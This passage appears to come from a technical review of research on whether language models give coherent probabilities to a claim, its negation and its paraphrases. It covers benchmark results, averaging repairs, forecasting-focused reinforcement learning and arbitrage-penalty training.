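Real claims don't always have an exact complement. One of the 48 was that schools had resumed in New Brunswick despite the COVID-19 pandemic. Both this claim and its natural negation seem to assume that the schools had closed, so both could be false if they had stayed open. That could justify probabilities that sum to less than one, but not the excess over one that Qwen3-4B showed. The answers were also single random draws, so noise may account for some of the gap.

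### Twenty-four worlds with two outcomes

The controlled benchmark avoids both problems. It has 24 small "worlds", each with exactly two possible outcomes, in six families of four:

- a switch is on or off
- a token is red or blue
- a number is even or odd
- a value is below a threshold, or at or above it
- an item is in a set or in the set's complement
- event A comes before event B, or B before A

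Neither statement in a complementary pair uses the word "not", and each has a paraphrase. Imel and Qi varied the agent's previous probability (0.25 or 0.75) and the share of its neighbours who disagreed (none, half or all). Each model answered 288 pairs with the evidence in the prompt and 288 without it.

Here, the negation gap and the paraphrase gap are each a difference between two answers, unlike in Fluri and colleagues' experiment. The models also always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not contribute to either gap.

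For every model, with and without evidence, the negation gap was larger than the paraphrase gap. Imel and Qi also replaced the second statement with an explicit negation, such as "is not red" for "is blue". The table gives the effect of the evidence and of this change:

| Model | Evidence | Negation gap with two affirmative statements | Effect of using "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Hidden | Larger than with evidence | Larger gap |
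| Qwen3-4B | Shown | 0.17, with no gap on 215 of 288 pairs | Larger gap on average, with big changes both ways in a few worlds |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hidden | Larger than with evidence | Larger gap |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Shown | Smaller than without evidence, with no gap on 210 of 288 pairs | Slightly larger gap |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hidden | Smaller than with evidence | Smaller gap |
| Gemma-3-4B | Shown | Larger than without evidence, across all six families | Smaller gap in most worlds |

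Qwen3-4B's mean gap was 0.17, but 215 pairs had no gap at all, so the other 73 must have averaged about 0.67. The record in the prompt gives the answer with certainty, so the correct probabilities are 1 and 0. Gaps that large mean that the model often gave both outcomes high probabilities or both low ones. These failures were concentrated in the families about event order, set membership and thresholds.

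The size of the gap also depended heavily on the choice of worlds. Imel and Qi used six of the 24 worlds, one from each family, for their follow-up experiments. On those six, showing Qwen3-4B the evidence increased its gap to about 0.3 instead of reducing it. The ratio of two to ten is therefore a rough guide even for these three models.

The comparison is imperfectly matched because a paraphrase changes only the wording of the claim, whereas the reversed prompt also changes the agent's previous probability and all four neighbours' probabilities. A model that handled 0.8 and 0.2 asymmetrically could have a negation gap even if it interpreted both claims correctly. A fairer control might change the numbers by a similar amount without reversing the claim, though it is hard to see how to do that without changing the correct answer.

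Imel and Qi tried two, four and eight neighbours with weak, moderate and strong opinions. The mean gap was above zero in all 54 combinations of model, evidence and neighbours, although about a third of the individual pairs had no gap. Random variation was not the main cause, since averaging 80 random answers per question reduced Llama-3.2-3B's gap with evidence only from 0.184 to 0.168.

### "Blue" and "not red"

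The original pairs don't contain the word "not", so misreading it cannot explain the main result. The explicit negations widened the gap for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, as one would expect if "not" were an additional source of error, but narrowed it for Gemma-3-4B.

Imel and Qi do not identify the reason for this difference. One possibility is that "not red" is easier to check against the evidence than "blue". If the record contains the word "red", a model can compare it directly with "the token is not red". To reject "the token is blue", it must also infer that a red token cannot be blue. A model that handles "not" well but often misses that inference would do better with the explicit negation. Li and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3.8-27B, whose first-token probabilities had a larger gap for "either Y or Z" than for "not X".

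Models may also differ in their default responses to negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared answers to ordinary questions with answers to negated versions, where the original answer was no longer acceptable. Models changed a correct answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. They also tended to give the same answer to many negated questions, which helped when that answer was a valid alternative and hurt when it was the one the negation ruled out. If small models each have a different default response to "not", the word could reduce the gap in one model and increase it in another. This remains a guess, because the study measured answers rather than probabilities.

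Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, found that language models' answers about which options are wrong often contradict their answers about which are right. GPT-4, for instance, chose C as the only correct answer to a maths question and then listed C among the incorrect ones. On a scale where 0% means the two answers agree completely, mean inconsistency was about 40% for GPT-4 and 60% to 80% for five open models. Rewording the instructions usually changed a model's score by only a few points.

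### Reminding the model of the rule

Imel and Qi also tried adding a short reminder to the prompt that the probabilities of two complementary statements sum to one. The reminder reduced Gemma-3-4B's gap, left Llama-3.2-3B's unchanged when the evidence was visible, and increased Qwen3-4B's by about 0.1 when the evidence was not visible.

The prompt that reduced the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 had them reason about both questions before answering. Imel and Qi's models could output only a single number, so they could not write out a probability for the other statement and compare the two. Telling a model the rule probably helps less than letting it work through the rule before it answers.

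### Two populations that should stay mirror images

To see what happens when these answers feed into later prompts, Imel and Qi arranged eight agents in a ring, each with four neighbours and a starting probability between 0.20 and 0.80. Agents in a second ring discussed the complementary claim, with each starting probability p replaced by 1 − p. If the model were coherent, the probabilities of each agent and its counterpart in the other ring would always sum to 1.

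After five rounds, the two populations had diverged for every model, with and without evidence. With the evidence visible, Qwen3-4B's divergence stayed between about 0.23 and 0.28 after the first round, and some pairs of populations ended as exact mirror images. Llama-3.2-3B's and Gemma-3-4B's divergence grew. Imel and Qi checked their simulator with an artificial agent that averaged its own probability with its neighbours' mean, and its two populations remained mirror images to within rounding error.

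A small bias can accumulate over rounds. Suppose each agent averages the probabilities in the same way but then adds 0.03, whatever the claim. Both populations start with a mean of 0.50. After one round each mean is 0.53, and the two sum to 1.06. After five rounds each mean is 0.65, and they sum to 1.30. If the agents instead ignored the earlier probabilities and misjudged the evidence in the same way every time, the gap would appear in the first round and stay the same size. Qwen3-4B's results look more like this second case, but Imel and Qi did not test why its divergence stopped growing.

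Wording also had a large effect on accuracy. With the evidence visible, Llama-3.2-3B's final Brier score was 0.071 when the agents discussed the original claims and 0.345 when they discussed the complements. The second score is worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 0.5, even though every prompt included an exact record of the answer. Someone who ran only one of these simulations could conclude that the group had found the truth or that it had moved away from it, depending on whether they used the original claims or the complements.

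### Averaging each answer with its complement

Imel and Qi repaired the answers by asking for both probabilities and combining them. If p is the model's probability for the claim and q is its probability for the complement, the repaired probability for the claim is

(p + 1 − q)/2.

Suppose the model gives 0.70 to "red" and 0.48 to "blue", which sum to 1.18. The second answer implies 0.52 for "red". Averaging 0.70 and 0.52 gives a repaired probability of 0.61 for "red", which leaves 0.39 for "blue". Each answer falls by 0.09, half of the 0.18 surplus.

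The repaired pair always sums to one, so its coherence is not evidence that the model has improved. Removing half of the surplus from each answer does improve the average Brier score, as it would for any incoherent pair. If the token is red, the score falls from 0.160 to 0.152.

But the answer to "red" alone scored 0.090, which is better than 0.152. For a single pair, one of the two answers always scores at least as well as the repaired probability, because the repaired probability lies between the two that the answers give for the claim, and the truth is at 0 or 1. The repair can beat both wordings only over a set of questions, when the better wording varies from one question to the next. For instance, suppose two claims are true, and one wording gives them probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4 while the other implies 0.4 and 1.0. Each wording has an average Brier score of 0.18. The repaired probabilities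 are both 0.7, which score 0.09.

In the feedback experiment, the agents' repaired answers became the inputs for the next round, so the algebra no longer guarantees any improvement. These are the Brier scores after five rounds with the evidence visible:

| Model | Original wording | Complementary wording | Mean of the two | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.147 |
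| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.116 |

The repair did better than the mean of the two wordings for all three models, but it beat both wordings only for Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over all five rounds, it also beat both wordings for Qwen3-4B. The experiment used only six worlds and one arrangement of the agents, so these differences could easily change with other material.

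The repair is still useful to someone who can't tell which wording is better. It avoids the worse wording's score, such as 0.345 for Llama-3.2-3B, but gives up the better wording's 0.071. It also needs two model calls per answer, while the reminder about complementary statements needs only one. At the final round, the reminder had a better mean score than the repair for Qwen3-4B (0.115) and Llama-3.2-3B (0.142). However, it made Gemma-3-4B slightly less accurate, and it left Qwen3-4B with a score of 0.000 under one wording and 0.229 under the other.

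Paleka and colleagues had tried a similar repair on forecasting questions. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks GPT-4o-mini for the probability of an event and of its negation, then returns the coherent forecast that earns the largest guaranteed profit against the two answers. For a negation pair, this means averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The two averages are nearly equal near the middle of the scale but differ near the ends. If a model gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its negation, the two estimates for the event are 0.89 and 0.99. Their ordinary average is 0.94, while the log-odds average is about 0.966.

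ArbitrageForecaster does not guarantee coherent estimates, because it generates a new negation for each question it receives. If a user asks the negated question, the program negates it again, and the result may be worded differently from the original. It still made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on negation, and applying it repeatedly helped further, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy.

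### Why forecasting studies find a smaller difference

On forecasting questions, GPT-4's negation gap was about 1.2 to 1.5 times its paraphrase gap after the correction for the four wordings that Fluri and colleagues used. This seems to conflict with Imel and Qi's range of two to ten, but GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio of about 2.4 to 3.2 is within that range.

Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons before answering, had an average arbitrage score of 0.07 for both negation and paraphrasing on questions from prediction markets. On questions based on news articles, it scored 0.08 for negation and 0.06 for paraphrasing. The arbitrage metric exaggerates differences between small gaps because it grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a ratio of 0.08 to 0.06 corresponds to gaps that differ by a factor of only about 1.15.

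The paraphrases probably explain part of the difference. There are few ways to reword "the token is red", and none is likely to suggest anything new about the token. A forecasting question can have a title and several sentences of detailed criteria, so a paraphrase may shift the emphasis or slightly change the meaning. Such changes increase the paraphrase gap and bring the ratio closer to one.

Random variation in a model's answers also brings the ratio of the negation gap to the paraphrase gap closer to one, because it adds to both gaps. Suppose that without this variation a model has a negation gap of 0.10 and a paraphrase gap of 0.02, a ratio of five. If random variation alone would produce a gap of 0.10, and the errors are roughly normal and independent, the measured gaps are about 0.14 and 0.10, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Imel and Qi's main experiment had almost no random variation,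 but forecasters that write out their reasoning can reach different conclusions each time.

The models differ as well. GPT-3.5-turbo's large negation gaps came mostly from answering the opposite question. Qwen3-4B's failures with visible evidence look similar, since most pairs were perfectly consistent and the rest were far off. Confusing the two outcomes can produce a gap close to 1, and an ordinary paraphrase is unlikely to cause that mistake. The ratio may therefore be high mainly in models that often make it, and fall towards one as it becomes rare. Testing GPT-4 on the 24 worlds, or Qwen3-4B on forecasting questions, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

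## Reinforcement learning for forecast accuracy

The methods described so far change the prompt or combine a model's answers afterwards. Another approach is to train the model to forecast better and check whether its answers also become more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on questions made from news articles. The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, was more accurate and more consistent under paraphrasing, but less consistent under negation.

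### Questions made from the news

Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025, three quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. A language model wrote three questions about each article. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best one for each article and rewrote any that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions.

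A typical question in this format is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The answers are always short phrases, usually the names of people or places.

Chandak and colleagues mostly avoided yes-or-no questions because a model that reasons badly still has an even chance of answering correctly, and the reward would then reinforce the bad reasoning. But training only on open-ended questions had not improved the model's yes-or-no forecasts in an earlier trial, so they added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus after the open-ended ones. Yes-or-no questions, the form that negation tests use, made up less than 4% of the training questions.

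### What the model writes

The prompt contains the question, some background, the criteria for deciding the answer and up to five excerpts from news articles. It also includes an explanation of the scoring rule and an instruction to maximize the score. The model reasons at length, then gives a short explanation, its single best answer and the probability that this answer is correct.

One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff in an announcement by 30 July 2025. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a probability of 0.85. Partway through training it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.6, and later it answered China with 0.3. The correct answer was India, so all three answers were wrong, but the model gave them lower probabilities as training went on.

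### The reward

If the model gives its answer a probability of q, the reward for an open-ended question is

- 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is correct
- −q² if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer has a chance t of being correct and the model reports a probability q. The expected reward is t + 2tq − q², which is highest when q = t, so the model does best by reporting its honest probability.

The extra 1 for a correct answer encourages the model to guess on hard questions. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model reports 10%, its expected reward is 0.11 with the extra 1 but only 0.01 without it. When Chandak and colleagues left out the extra 1, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero about 40% of the time. Including it reduced this to about 4%.

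For yes-or-no questions, the reward is the negative Brier score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model. In both cases, each reward depends on the forecast and outcome for one question.

During training, OpenForecaster-8B wrote eight responses to each question. The training algorithm then made the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to produce responses like the others. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model.

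### Consistency before and after training

Chandak and colleagues tested both versions of the model on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, which applies ten consistency checks to yes-or-no questions that resolve as late as 2028. They did not supply news articles for this test. The arbitrage score is the profit a trader can guarantee against the model's probabilities when payouts depend on the logarithms of the prices. The frequentist score compares the size of a contradiction with the expected random error. Lower scores are better on both measures.

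| Check | Arbitrage, before | Arbitrage, after | Frequentist, before | Frequentist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| A or B | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| Mean of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.165 |

The arbitrage score got worse on only one of the ten checks, negation, where it rose by 46%. The mean of all ten fell by 15%, and would have fallen by 25% without negation.

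The paper's main text claims overall improvements of 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist metric, but its appendix and a post about the model, *OpenForecaster*, give 15% and 4%, which match the scores for the individual checks. The abstract of *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, still says that training improved consistency, which is true on average but not for negation.

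These results come from one model, and Chandak and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated-question control for them. The negation score rose on both metrics, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the metrics are not independent evidence because both use the same forecasts.

### What the scores mean as gaps

For a negation pair, let p be the model's probability for the event, and let r be one minus its probability for the complement. The arbitrage score is

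−2 ln(√(pr) + √((1 − p)(1 − r))).

If p is 0.5, a score of 0.043 corresponds to a negation gap of about 0.20, and a score of 0.063 to a gap of about 0.24. The same conversion gives paraphrase gaps of about 0.17 before training and 0.14 after.

These figures are not the mean gaps, because the score is not proportional to the gap. If half of the pairs had no gap and the other half had a gap of 0.275, again with one forecast at 0.5, the mean score would still be 0.043, but the mean gap would be only about 0.14. The score also depends on how extreme the forecasts are. A model that gives an event 0.05 directly and 0.175 by implication scores 0.043 with a gap of 0.125.

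A pair with a score of s has a gap of at most √(1 − e^(−s)), and the same limit applies to the mean gap when s is the mean score. OpenForecaster-8B's mean negation gap was therefore at most 0.21 before training and at most 0.25 after. These upper limits do not prove that the mean gap grew. The frequentist score, which rose by 37%, is better evidence that it did, because that score grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

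### Why rewarding accuracy need not teach complementarity

A forecaster that always reported the correct probability given its evidence would have no negation gap, so perfect training for accuracy would also produce coherence. Actual training stops far short of that, and along the way accuracy can improve while coherence gets worse. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.40 and its complement 0.55, and the event happens. If training raises the first forecast to 0.60 but leaves the second unchanged, the Brier score for the event improves from 0.36 to 0.16, while the negation gap grows from 0.05 to 0.15.

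The form of the training questions makes this possible. When the model names a future prime minister with a probability of 0.3, it does not also have to give the probability that someone else will get the job. The score is calculated as if the model gave every other answer a probability of zero, which Chandak and colleagues acknowledge is technically incorrect. They also do not describe training on the complements of the yes-or-no questions.

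The paper mentions the worse negation score but does not explain it, so any account of the cause is conjecture. The model may have learned to give low probabilities in general. Suppose 35% of the yes-or-no training questions resolve "yes". A model that knows nothing else about a question gets the best expected reward by answering 0.35. If it also answers 0.35 for the complement, the two answers sum to 0.70 instead of 1. The open-ended questions could encourage the same habit, since even after training the model's best guess was right on only about a third of the test questions.

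Some of the other scores fit this explanation. Subtracting 0.1 from every forecast lowers P(A) + P(B) by 0.2 but P(A or B) by only 0.1, so the forecasts become more likely to break the rule that P(A or B) cannot exceed P(A) + P(B). For the same reason, they become less likely to break the rule that P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. After training, the score for "A and B" improved a great deal, while the score for "A or B" improved slightly on one metric and got worse on the other.

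But the model also did better on a check that P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B and not A). Lower forecasts should have made that result worse, unless the sum had previously exceeded P(A or B).

Alternatively, the model may have confused two kinds of probability. For open-ended questions, it learned to report its confidence in its own answer, but a yes-or-no question requires the probability of "yes". Suppose it is 80% sure that an event will not happen. If it reports its confidence in "no" for the question and in "yes" for the complement, it writes 0.8 both times, and the sum is 1.6. The 2,000 Metaculus questions should have discouraged this mistake, but they may not have eliminated it.

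The sums would mostly be below one under the first explanation and above one under the second. The signed negation gap would therefore help distinguish them, but Chandak and colleagues published only unsigned scores. They also trained separate versions on yes-or-no questions alone, open-ended questions alone and a mixture, and reported accuracy and Brier scores for these versions but not consistency. Running the negation test on them would show whether the open-ended questions were responsible.

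The cause of the lower paraphrase score has also not been established. Training may have made the model's reasoning less variable, which would bring its answers to two wordings closer together, but this should also have reduced the negation gap. If variability did fall, the systematic part of the negation gap must have grown enough to more than offset that reduction.

Adding the complement of every yes-or-no question to the training data would give the model a weak incentive to be coherent. Removing a negation gap of 0.24 improves the average Brier score of the two forecasts by only about 0.014. By comparison, the reward for a single forecast of 0.7 differs by 0.40 depending on the outcome: it is −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not.

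### Does better calibration close the gaps?

OpenForecaster-8B's training also improved its calibration, including on factual and scientific questions unrelated to forecasting, but its negation score got worse. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) investigated more broadly whether changes that reduce calibration error also make a model's confidence coherent, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They tested paraphrases but did not test events against their complements.

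Their main measure of confidence is how often the model repeats an answer. If it names the same city in 12 of 16 answers to a question, its confidence is 0.75. They compare this confidence across different wordings of the question. Unlike the paraphrase gap, the comparison ignores which answer the model gave, so naming Paris 12 times under one wording and Lyon 12 times under another would count as perfectly consistent.

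They also tested whether a model's confidence in a two-step question equals its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second given the first, as the multiplication rule requires. The table shows the effect of three changes:

| Change | Calibration error | Spread across paraphrases | Error on the multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step | 0.271 to 0.212 | 0.498 to 0.488 | 0.244 to 0.144 |
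| Using 16 answers per question instead of 4, six models | 0.436 to 0.339 | 0.438 to 0.508 | Not reported |
| Training Llama-3.1-70B on human feedback | 0.365 to 0.325 | Not reported | 15% worse |

An instruction to reason step by step reduced the calibration error by 22% and the error on the multiplication rule by 41%, but reduced the spread across paraphrases by only 2%. The abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that common interventions leave violations of the probability rules unchanged.

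The spreads of about 0.5 look very large partly because they cover about six wordings of each fact. Using four wordings had the same inflating effect in Fluri and colleagues' test. In the main experiment, which compared two wordings on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean difference was 0.163.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among the LLaMA models, the spread increased from 0.252 at 1 billion parameters to 0.625 at 70 billion. This may be partly because a small model that gives many different answers has low confidence under every wording, so its confidence can't vary much between wordings.

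In an abstract for the same project, Matta and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on the Brier score improved its coherence less than penalizing it for Dutch books did. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that well-calibrated methods can give a different confidence when the prompt is reworded, or the same confidence when the answer's meaning changes.

Some calibration methods work by correcting incoherence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model produce rival answers to a question, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and uses the total to scale down its confidence in the original answer. This gave better calibration than presenting all the answers together. The simplest version of this correction is to divide each probability by the total. The earlier probabilities of 0.5 for Trump and 0.7 for someone else add up to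 1.2, so they would become about 0.42 and 0.58.

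## Training directly against incoherent probabilities

OpenForecaster-8B's reward scored each forecast separately, so it didn't directly penalize contradictions between forecasts. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) instead trained small open models by scoring related answers together. The penalty was the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's contradictory probabilities (a Dutch book). Most negation gaps almost disappeared, and the smallest model lost no measurable factual accuracy.

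The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Dragonevskiy set success criteria before each experiment but did not register them publicly. The models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions are about known facts and invented objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

Each score is the guaranteed profit per unit staked, the measure Andrews and Sarkar used. The score for a pair of answers is therefore half the gap.

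### A first test that argued against training

Dragonevskiy first measured four models without further training: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B. The test had 600 sets of related statements, such as a statement with its negation or a chain of comparisons. The models answered in three formats (Russian yes/no, English true/false and a Russian numbered choice), and the scores were based on first-token probabilities.

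Dragonevskiy planned to abandon the project if every model's median score was below 0.05. All four medians were, and the highest was 0.024. He accepted that result for the planned measure but continued because the median did not reflect large errors on some kinds of question. On negation pairs in the Russian yes/no format, the 1.5B model's median score was 0.472, a gap of 0.94, because it gave nearly the same extreme answer to a statement and its negation. The abstract gives the profits from such bets as "up to 0.15", which matches the 1.5B model's average across formats but is far below its median on these pairs.

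The 7B model had almost no gaps on capital cities, but its median scores on mountain heights and river lengths were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Its overall median was low partly because it was overconfident, giving answers near 0 or 1 to most questions. SmolLM3-3B was, rightly, much more confident about real things than invented ones.

The readout also inverted the model's answers in one format, because a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was the first token of the Russian word for "true". Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run.

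### How the penalty works

Each training step has four parts:

1. A program fills templates with real content, such as capitals, or with invented objects. It knows which statements negate each other, so it can calculate a guaranteed profit without knowing which are true.
2. The model gives a probability for each statement in the Russian yes/no format and the English true/false format.
3. A trader bets against the answers to negation pairs within one format and to single statements asked in both formats. Its profit is half the gap in each case.
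4. The training algorithm adds a multiple of the profit to the ordinary loss for answering factual questions correctly, then adjusts the model to reduce the total.

Dragonevskiy calls the rule for two formats the "law of one price", because a claim should get the same probability however someone asks about it. Changing the format is an unusually demanding kind of paraphrase, since both the language and the answer options change.

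In the first training experiment, with the 1.5B Qwen model, the median negation score was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a control trained only on facts. But two of the four runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that runs could fail either by answering 50% to everything, which is perfectly coherent, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. The experiment failed its planned test of factual accuracy, and it missed its target for the two formats because its results overlapped with the control's.

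The second experiment added an anchor, a penalty of (p − t)² on each statement of known truth, where t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The full loss was

task loss + 0.3 × profit + 0.5 × (p − t)².

An answer of 50% to a true statement now receives a penalty of 0.125. Statements about invented objects were exempt from this penalty, because 50% is a reasonable answer when there is no evidence.

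The anchor term alone penalizes small contradictions only weakly. Closing a gap of 0.02 by moving each answer by 0.01 lowers the anchor term by 0.0001 and the trader's term by 0.003, thirty times as much.

### What the trader and the anchor each contributed

To separate the two effects, Dragonevskiy also trained models with the anchor but no trader. The negation column gives median scores and the two-format column gives means, averaged over ten runs for each kind of training.

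| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Negation, median | Two formats, mean | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.553 |
| Control, trained on facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.832 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 | Not reported |
| Facts, anchor and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.848 |

The median negation gap is 0.56 for the control, 0.24 with the anchor alone and 0.003 with the trader added. The anchor reduces the gap by a factor of 2.4, and the trader reduces it by a further factor of about 80. The anchor helps with negation because it directly trains the answer to a negation towards 1 − t.

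The anchor did not reduce the difference between formats. Its score of 0.137 is slightly worse than the control's 0.116, though the gap is within the variation between runs. Adding the trader reduced the score to 0.041, which still leaves the two answers 0.08 apart on average.

The negation result looks stronger as a median than it would as a mean. Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family, and reported both the median and the mean. The median score fell from 0.086 to zero at four decimal places, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. A mean of 0.076 corresponds to an average gap of 0.15, which could come from a gap of 1 on 15% of pairs and none on the rest. The Qwen model may have a similar minority of large gaps, but its mean is not in the paper.

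Factual accuracy did not fall. The trader's models scored 0.848 and the control 0.832, a difference too small to count as a gain because individual runs varied by about 0.03. On questions that required chaining comparisons, the trader's models scored 0.914 and the control 0.940, also within the variation. The second experiment passed all its planned tests, though exactly eight of ten runs avoided collapse, the minimum needed to pass the stability test.

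### Does the training carry over?

Every score in that table comes from statements the model had not seen in training, but they use the same templates as the training statements. A harder test uses a logical relation that the trader never bet on: if one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, then the first must be higher than the third. The mean score for contradictions of this kind was 0.0036 in the untrained model, 0.020 in the control and 0.0015 with the trader. Training on facts alone had therefore made the model less coherent, while training with the trader made it more coherent than the untrained model. Conjunctions showed almost no improvement. In the first experiment, their mean score was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after training with the trader.

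Dragonevskiy also tested a new negation phrase in Russian, replacing "it is not the case that" with "it is false that". The weights of the original Qwen models trained with the trader no longer existed, so the main test used Phi-3.5-mini. The trained model's median score was 0.0052 on the new wording, compared with 0.0000076 on the wording used in training. The control scored 0.126 on the new wording. The model had learned something specific to the old phrase, but the remaining gap was only about 0.01, so most of the improvement carried over. The test covered only one new phrase, placed in familiar sentences.

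The results were worse for the 7B Qwen model. Its median negation score fell from 0.118 to zero, but its two-format score fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, which is just short of the planned halving when calculated from the paper's unrounded figures. The model also failed the planned tests of accuracy and stability. In one of four runs, its accuracy on true-or-false facts fell to 0.513, close to guessing. Reducing the weight of the trader's term or increasing the anchor's weight prevented this drop in four further runs, two for each change. Dragonevskiy rightly treats these further runs as exploratory.

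Outside the templates, no program can list which sentences contradict each other. Dragonevskiy tested whether a trader could find the contradictions itself by giving a small neural network four genuine pairs and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features such as shared words. It learned to place 75% of its bets on the genuine pairs, up from about half, and the resulting model was about as coherent as before. However, accuracy on chained comparisons was only 0.735. No experiment used ordinary, unscripted text.

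### Correcting the answers without training

Replacing a model's answers with the nearest coherent ones takes less compute than training it. For a negation pair, this is the same averaging that Imel and Qi used. For two paraphrases, both answers become their average. Dragonevskiy applied this to the untrained model's answers to 206 pairs of real-world statements. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on negation pairs but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on paraphrase pairs.

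Accuracy can fall even though averaging the probabilities for two paraphrases improves their mean Brier score whenever they differ. Accuracy depends only on whether each probability is on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose a statement is true, and the model gives it 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in the other. Only the first answer counts as correct. After averaging, both are 0.45 and count as wrong, although the mean Brier score improves from 0.3125 to 0.3025.

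With 0.65 and 0.45, averaging would have made both answers correct. This second case is more common if a model has useful knowledge, because its wrong answers tend to be closer to 0.5 than its right ones. An accuracy of 0.500 suggests that this model had no useful knowledge to combine, so averaging could move its answers toward or away from the truth. The fall in accuracy is at most 13 of the 412 statements, which could well be chance.

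A bias towards "yes" would explain why negation pairs gained more. Suppose a model would give 0.6 to a true statement and 0.4 to its negation without the bias, which adds 0.2 to each. It then answers 0.8 and 0.6, so it accepts both. These sum to 1.4, and subtracting half of the excess over 1 from each restores 0.6 and 0.4. In a paraphrase pair, the same bias raises both answers equally, so averaging them cannot remove it. Dragonevskiy did not test this explanation.

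Dragonevskiy concludes that training has an advantage over correction because the trained model was both coherent and more accurate. But the trained model had also learned from labelled facts, and training on those facts alone raised the control's accuracy to 0.832. A fairer comparison would apply the correction to the control's answers.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested another correction on dice rolls, where the true probabilities are known. They took Gemma-2-9B's probabilities for an event and its negation and divided each by the sum of the two. Across 480 such pairs, the mean negation gap fell from 0.137 to 0.002, but the mean squared error against the true probabilities rose from 0.093 to 0.101, a difference that was not statistically significant. A single pair with both probabilities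 at zero would account for the remaining gap, because the correction cannot divide by a sum of zero.

Dividing two probabilities by their total can turn two uninformative answers into a confident one. If a model gives 0.02 to an event and 0.10 to its complement, division produces 0.17 and 0.83, while adding half the shortfall to each produces 0.46 and 0.54. The second method always reduces the squared error, by a quarter of the squared gap on average. In the dice experiment, it would have lowered the error to 0.088 or less.

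### The case for training on consistency

Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect any model that learns by predicting text to contradict itself. Suppose half of the texts on a subject come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the first usually writes formally. A perfect predictor might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in formal text and 0.3 in informal text. Both correctly predict what the text will say. But a person asking whether the claim is true could use either style, and their choice is not evidence about the answer. Neither more data nor a larger model would remove this paraphrase gap of 0.4. The paper's theorem gives the guaranteed profit in such a case as 0.4, but this is for a stake of two units, so the profit per unit, which is how the paper defines it, is 0.2.

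Scoring answers one at a time cannot detect this kind of fault. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it belongs to a large class of such faults. For example, a model that changes its answer to please the user may seem reasonable in each conversation, and the problem is visible only when someone compares the conversations. They propose training on a function that scores sets of related answers together. The function could be used as a strict constraint, as an added penalty like the trader's profit, or to move the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers. They argue that this is practical because checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a correct one, so language models can do much of the checking. They also hope that training on some relations will teach consistency in general, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow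 others. The unchanged score for conjunctions is weak evidence against this.

To settle which relations to enforce, Andrews proposes penalizing the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities for a set of events. This penalty covers every relation among those events at once. Andrews also suggests asking about each event in several wordings, so that different answers to paraphrases count as contradictions, and using a second model to look for questions that expose new contradictions.

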